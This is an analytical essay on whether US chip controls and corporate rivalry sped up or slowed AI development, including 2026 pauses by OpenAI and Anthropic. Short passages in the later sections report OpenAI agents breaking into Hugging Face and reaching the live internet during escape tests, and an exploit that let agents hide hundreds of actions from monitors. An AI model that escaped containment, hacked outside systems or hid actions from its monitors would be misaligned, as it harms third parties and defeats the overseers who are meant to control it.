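Even a simple comparison of Chinese computing power before and after the chip controls is unreliable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study with a database of large AI systems, recorded fewer new Chinese systems in 2021 and 2022, a fall that began before the controls, and more again in 2024. It also explains that Chinese owners had become more secretive because announcements of new machines had often led to American restrictions, and that owners of smuggled chips had even more to hide. The database covers only 10 to 20 per cent of China's computing power, and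 a rise in coverage from the bottom to the top of that range would double the recorded total even if nobody had built anything.

The evidence from people in the industry is more direct. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less predictable. A Chinese company might want its government to hear such complaints, but one would expect costs to rise when the best supplier leaves the market.

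Critics argue that Chinese firms got around the rules. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) examines Tencent, whose published code contained clues about which chips its researchers had used. The paper finds that major Chinese firms still had access to banned chips, and that they also trained strong models on permitted ones such as the H20. This shows that the controls didn't fully block access, but not how many chips Tencent would have had without them. The controls may still have kept firms from getting most of the chips they wanted.

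DeepSeek based R1 on V3, which it trained on H800 chips. Nvidia could legally sell those chips to China until October 2023, so V3 is evidence about the first, looser version of the export controls. The stricter versions could only affect later models, once developers needed more chips than they had already bought. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) leaves out the possibility of legal purchase when it presents R1 as a dilemma for defenders of the controls. It argues that either the ban worked and DeepSeek succeeded without America's best chips, or DeepSeek obtained them illegally and the ban failed.

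The controls probably had their clearest effect on Chinese chip-making. Without the best Dutch machines, Chinese factories had to make advanced chips with older equipment, in more steps and with more waste. Huawei still surprised Washington in 2023 with a phone containing an advanced Chinese-made processor, but making AI chips in quantity was harder. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Kessler had an interest in saying that his policy worked, but even twice his figure would be far below Nvidia's sales.

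The controls also cost American firms money. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and their co-authors estimated in 2024, based on a comparison with other American companies, that suppliers of restricted Chinese customers had lost $130 billion in market value. They found little sign that the suppliers had replaced those customers. The study covers export restrictions on named Chinese firms, not the AI chip rules alone. For Nvidia, the worldwide AI boom more than made up for any such loss, so the controls are unlikely to have slowed American chip research much.

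### Did they make Chinese researchers more efficient?

DeepSeek's engineers adapted to the H800, which calculated quickly but exchanged data with other chips slowly. They reserved part of each chip for managing data traffic and arranged the work so that chips could calculate while waiting for data. They also used less precise numbers, which take up less memory, and designed the model to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each word fragment.

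With about 14.8 trillion word fragments of training data, V3 needed roughly

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek trained V3 with about a sixth of the compute estimated for GPT-4. But it finished training V3 a full 28 months after OpenAI finished GPT-4, and AI developers everywhere had become more efficient in the meantime. Researchers led by Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which would cut it to about an eleventh over that period. The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from a quarter to a fiftieth, and V3 was better than the original GPT-4. Even so, V3's efficiency was not far from what one would expect without chip controls. Dario Amodei, who lobbies for tighter controls, made a similar argument in January 2025.

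Scarcity probably influenced which problems Chinese researchers worked on. An engineer with unlimited H100s has little reason to spend months speeding up the connections of an H800. But a gain in efficiency makes up for a loss of chips only if it is at least as large. If the controls cut a laboratory's computing power to a quarter and led its researchers to double their efficiency, the laboratory could still do only half as much as before.

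DeepSeek also published its methods, so an American company with ten times as many chips could adopt them and gain ten times as much in absolute terms. The controls may therefore have sped up frontier AI in the United States as well, if they did push Chinese researchers towards efficiency.

### Slower at first, perhaps faster later

People who disagree about whether the controls slowed China or spurred it are often talking about different periods. In the first year or two, stockpiles, smuggling and legal substitutes reduce the controls' effect. After that, the shortage matters more, because the largest training runs need several times as many chips each year. Much later, the controls could help China if companies that can't rely on Nvidia buy Chinese chips, which would fund better Chinese factories.

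Suppose that without controls China's AI computing power would double every year. With controls, it grows by only 50% a year for five years, after which a stronger domestic industry allows it to multiply by 2.5 each year. After the first five years, China has about a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have had. It takes another six and a half years to catch up, so China is behind where it would have been for more than eleven years and ahead after that.

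The growth rates are invented, but the example shows why people who agree about the facts can disagree about the policy. Someone who expects AGI within five years will want the controls, because their long-term drawbacks come too late to matter, while someone who expects a long industrial contest may prefer to keep China dependent on American chips.

A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief concedes that the chip controls may have slowed the training of new Chinese models but argues that they did nothing to reduce China's advantages in diffusion, citing more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's models. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training a new one, so a shortage can hold back a laboratory without stopping a factory from using AI. Phenomenal World reports that many new Chinese data centres were partly idle in 2025. Their spare chips were of little use to a developer who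 needed a large number of the best chips in one place.

The reopening of sales was a poor second test of whether the shortage was holding back Chinese progress, because Beijing limited purchases. It advised against buying the H20 after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and the internet regulator later banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether. If progress was slow to pick up after sales resumed, that could mean either that the chips had never mattered much or that Chinese companies were not free to buy them.

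## What made AI companies move faster or slower

The managers of AI companies decide when to train and release a model, whatever governments subsidise or ban. Court exhibits, leaked memos and published policies sometimes show which rival they had in mind. These sources can mislead, because lawyers choose the exhibits, people with a grievance often leak the memos, and companies write the policies knowing that critics and regulators will read them.

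### Google in the emails, China in the pitch

OpenAI began as a response to Google. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Musk replied that the idea was "probably worth a conversation", and they founded OpenAI about six months later, according to Tom's Hardware.

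Google worried OpenAI's founders because it owned DeepMind. Musk wrote in 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won. DeepMind also competed for OpenAI's recruits. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* recounts that Altman heard DeepMind was about to make them all "massive counteroffers". In an email from the summer of 2015, described by The Decoder, Altman promised to create the first AGI.

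In July 2017, the day after Beijing published its AI plan, Musk sent his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever a news story about it and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. He was worried about theft, which is a reason to keep work secret but not necessarily to move faster.

OpenAI's founders wrote these emails in private, and they wrote the earliest ones before Washington talked much about a race with China. But Musk's lawyers used some of the emails to argue that OpenAI had broken a founding promise, and OpenAI published others to defend itself. Altman was also asking Musk for help, and Musk already feared DeepMind, so Altman had reason to mention Google whatever his own views were.

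In 2017, Altman warned US intelligence officials of a supposed Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a New Yorker account relayed by Transformer. The officials could not confirm that the project existed. Altman may have believed a rumour, and the account depends on what people remembered years later. Still, he named China to officials who feared it, as he had earlier named Google to a man who feared Google, so his choice of rival is weak evidence of what drove him.

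### Releases brought forward

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the public, partly because a search company has more to lose from wrong answers than a start-up does. A few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", the New York Times reported. In January 2023 the newspaper described a Google presentation with plans to speed up product reviews and "recalibrate" the risk the company would accept. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a search engine that used OpenAI's technology.

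OpenAI may also have released ChatGPT sooner because it feared rivals. People at the company told the New York Times that executives rushed it out because another company might release a chatbot first. Anthropic had finished an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. That decision delayed a race by a few months at most, because OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway.

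Later decisions on timing follow the same pattern, with one Chinese exception.

| Decision | Rival | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google announces Bard, February 2023 | Microsoft and OpenAI | Strong: internal documents and matching dates | Leakers may have picked the most dramatic documents |
| OpenAI presents GPT-4o a day before Google's annual conference, May 2024 | Google | Fair: unnamed staff told the Wall Street Journal that executives wanted to get in first, and the Washington Post that safety tests took one week | OpenAI denied cutting corners |
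| Altman promises to "pull up some releases", January 2025 | DeepSeek | Strong for the promise, weak for its effect | OpenAI had scheduled its next model, o3-mini, before R1 came out |
| OpenAI cuts some safety testing from months to days, by April 2025 | Google, Meta and xAI | Fair: eight people told the Financial Times | OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Google | Fair: Altman had declared his own "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 | An OpenAI executive said the model had been in preparation for months |

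The Bard case is the most convincing, because Google already had the technology and changed its mind within weeks of a competitor's launch. The DeepSeek case is the only one with a Chinese rival, and even there Altman was responding to a product, which he called "a new competitor".

Most of these decisions changed when the public got a model, not when engineers could build one. Presenting GPT-4o before Google's conference may have moved an announcement by a few days. Shortening testing can have a larger effect. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months, so cutting that to a few days would bring a similar model to customers almost half a year sooner, although its training would finish on the same date. An early release can also speed up development indirectly by bringing in money and alarming competitors.

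Reports that an AI company neglected safety don't always identify a rival it was trying to beat. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Competition is an obvious explanation, but outsiders could not have distinguished it from overconfidence or a wish to save money.

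### Safety rules that depend on competitors

OpenAI put its concern about competitors into its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the policy under which it tests models for severe dangers and decides on safeguards. Suppose another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if it

- has rigorously confirmed that this has happened;
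- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- announces the change publicly;
- stays more protective than the other developer.

The rule applies to any frontier developer, so OpenAI could invoke it because of a company in Hangzhou or one in San Francisco.

If several companies adopted such a rule, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. For example, if three companies had safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a fourth released an equally dangerous model with safeguards rated 3, each of the three could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the fourth. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this from causing harm, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, and a company can always argue that it adds little to a danger that already exists.

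Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that making such a promise alone did not make much sense while competitors sped ahead.

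Anthropic itself expects that lead to be rare. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Dario Amodei as writing that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". In June 2026 Anthropic also pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay by a software engineer, argues that Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival would always refuse.

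Clauses that let a company lower its standards are good evidence of what its managers worry about, because the company gains no praise for including them. But they only show what the company wants to be free to do. It may never use that freedom, or it may cut corners for reasons not found in any policy.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This and later incidents led OpenAI to twice stop some of its training. Anthropic held back a finished model and later delayed a new one.

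| Company | What it held back | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its Mythos model | February to June | Its ability to find and exploit software flaws |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same |
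| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better protection against theft, and better alignment |

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. Alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend.

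Both OpenAI pauses were partial. During the one in August, the company continued smaller training runs to test its new safeguards, according to Profile's Russian report *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. The monitoring OpenAI added after the July attack takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the models it watches. OpenAI will need that extra computing for as long as the monitoring lasts, which could slow it more than the two-week pause did.

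After the September incident, OpenAI ordered teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, the company acknowledged in a statement carried by Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training. Its frontier models now train offline and practise on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

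Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay in November. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, having already moved dozens. It has also postponed the general release of some advanced models. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it to help build more capable ones. But smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic had released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

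Outsiders can't check the delay, because only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start. Tech Trenches makes this complaint but also cites the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October, lists a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors, and false statements in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. The shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning Amodei announced the delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the announcement may have had little to do with the rise.

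### Whether rivals slowed down or gained

Competitors did not visibly stop. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes Meta as speeding up when OpenAI paused in August. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a hostile article about Anthropic. Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents.

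Google must have started on these models before Anthropic disclosed its delay in late October, because developers take months to train and test them. The releases are therefore not evidence that Google gained from Anthropic's restraint, though they show that Google was not waiting for other developers. If Anthropic's delay gave rivals an advantage, it would appear in 2027, when Anthropic's next model comes out later than planned.

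OpenAI's August pause did not obviously set the company back either. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the model set a new record on Epoch's index. The only estimate of how much Anthropic lost by holding back Mythos comes from Amodei, who wrote in October that the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He had an interest in making the loss sound large. The delay does fit the February policy, since Anthropic waited when it believed it was ahead.

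On 22 October, after OpenAI had restarted training, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research described an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A few hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become. Such a limit might restrain a future system, but it is different from postponing the next training run.

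### Why a long pause would be different

An 11-day pause is too short to show up in Epoch's index. The index rises by about 14 points a year, so stopping all progress for 11 days would lower the best score by 0.4 points, and stopping for six weeks would lower it by 1.6. Both drops are much smaller than Epoch's 90 per cent prediction interval for a model released at the same time as Astra, which is nine points wide.

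Rivals also can't build a data centre or finish a large training run in 11 days, so their failure to exploit the pause is weak evidence of what they would do if a competitor stopped for a year. In Gan's model of three racing companies, the others don't react when one slows down slightly.

An incident also gives a company selfish reasons to stop. After OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, the company risked lawsuits and losing customers if it did nothing, and the same flaw could have spoiled its next training run. Its pauses show that managers will stop to fix something that has visibly broken, but it is less clear whether they would give up a lead because of a danger that hasn't yet appeared.

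During a short pause, a company keeps its staff and chips and can do security work it would have needed to do anyway. After a year, some engineers would have left for competitors, the chips would be out of date, and investors would be asking when they would get their money back. The effect of a year-long pause would therefore not simply be 26 times that of a two-week pause.

Anthropic's November delay is the closest to a real test, because it is longer and no incident forced it. But Anthropic could afford to wait, having just raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market listing in history. If Google or OpenAI has moved ahead by January, Anthropic's decision on whether to extend the delay will be more informative than the first six weeks.

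### What Amodei wrote about China

Before mentioning China, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make AI's risks more acute. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

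An Anthropic co-founder proposed slowing AI development on the condition that China not overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted tighter limits on exports of chips and chip-making machines, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation (training a model on another model's answers). He called the possibility that China would refuse to slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his plan, Laurie Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*.

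Amodei hoped that slowing down would give safety work "an extra year or two", but he puts the American lead over major Chinese developers at rarely more than six to twelve months. If China continued at full speed, a one-year slowdown would erase that lead. His plan therefore needs either Chinese cooperation or controls that slow China by a similar amount, unless Chinese companies mostly follow American ones, in which case an American slowdown would leave them less to copy.

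Chinese state media saw the plan as a way to hold China back, and some American critics doubt its premise. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't just stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without explaining how a slightly better model would result in military domination. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A leader does benefit if all companies keep their current positions, but his request could be right even if it was self-interested.

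Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators too. Three days after the essay appeared, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said that Meta had already delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. Under his approach, each company would judge its own models and none would have to consider the combined pace. According to thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have only partly kept the promise on evaluators, letting them in without giving them the full access of an employee.

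### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and several other executives attended without signing. Under the voluntary, one-page accord, each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the whole system.

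The passages of the accord quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) do not address the speed of development. They set no limit on training compute, no minimum time for tests and no waiting period before a model helps to build its successor. They also don't specify a result that would require a company to stop. A company could double its pace and an auditor could still confirm that every control worked.

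The accord's signatories agreed to meet and develop common standards, and wrote that it might later make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the accord "a start". But the administration's next step was a "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

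Amodei now wants Congress to slow AI development by requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that rules suited to companies with many lawyers let incumbents keep new competitors out.

### China as a motive and as an excuse

Judging by these decisions, when a rival makes managers hurry, it is usually another American company. In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could build frontier or near-frontier models. The size of the lead also matters, because a six-week delay uses up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months over China.

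Some companies have acted on their concern about China. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are in China, according to Senate testimony by Chhabra (2025), a former White House official who works for Anthropic. Turning away customers is better evidence of sincere concern than publishing an essay, though it also keeps Claude away from firms that might copy it. Even a sincere fear of China may not determine when a company launches a product.

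AI companies can use China as an excuse for moving fast, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is racing China or a commercial rival such as Google. A company can give whichever reason its audience prefers, and national security sounds better than market share. The best check is to ask what the company would do if China slowed down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives three reasons for rejecting a complete pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be made safe. A binding agreement with China would remove only the first. Thezvi wants him to state whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

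Amodei admits that a company that takes the lead to set a good example speeds up the whole field, but he argues that competition can also spread caution. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. He is describing his own success, but the effect is plausible where skilled people are scarce.

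Rivalry between states reinforces rivalry between companies most clearly by blocking agreements or limits that would slow them down. American companies that agreed to slow down together could break competition law, which is probably why Amodei expects some kinds of coordination to need government support. Trump has rejected a slowdown because he wants to keep America's lead over China. Unless the US government permits an agreement or imposes a limit, each company has to assume that the others will continue. Fear of China can therefore keep American companies racing each other even if they don't consider China when choosing release dates.

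An American developer with no domestic competitors would find it easier to delay. Even if it led China by only six months, it could take four six-week delays and still be ahead. But a manager might not want to delay at all if they believed that self-improving AI could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent advantage.
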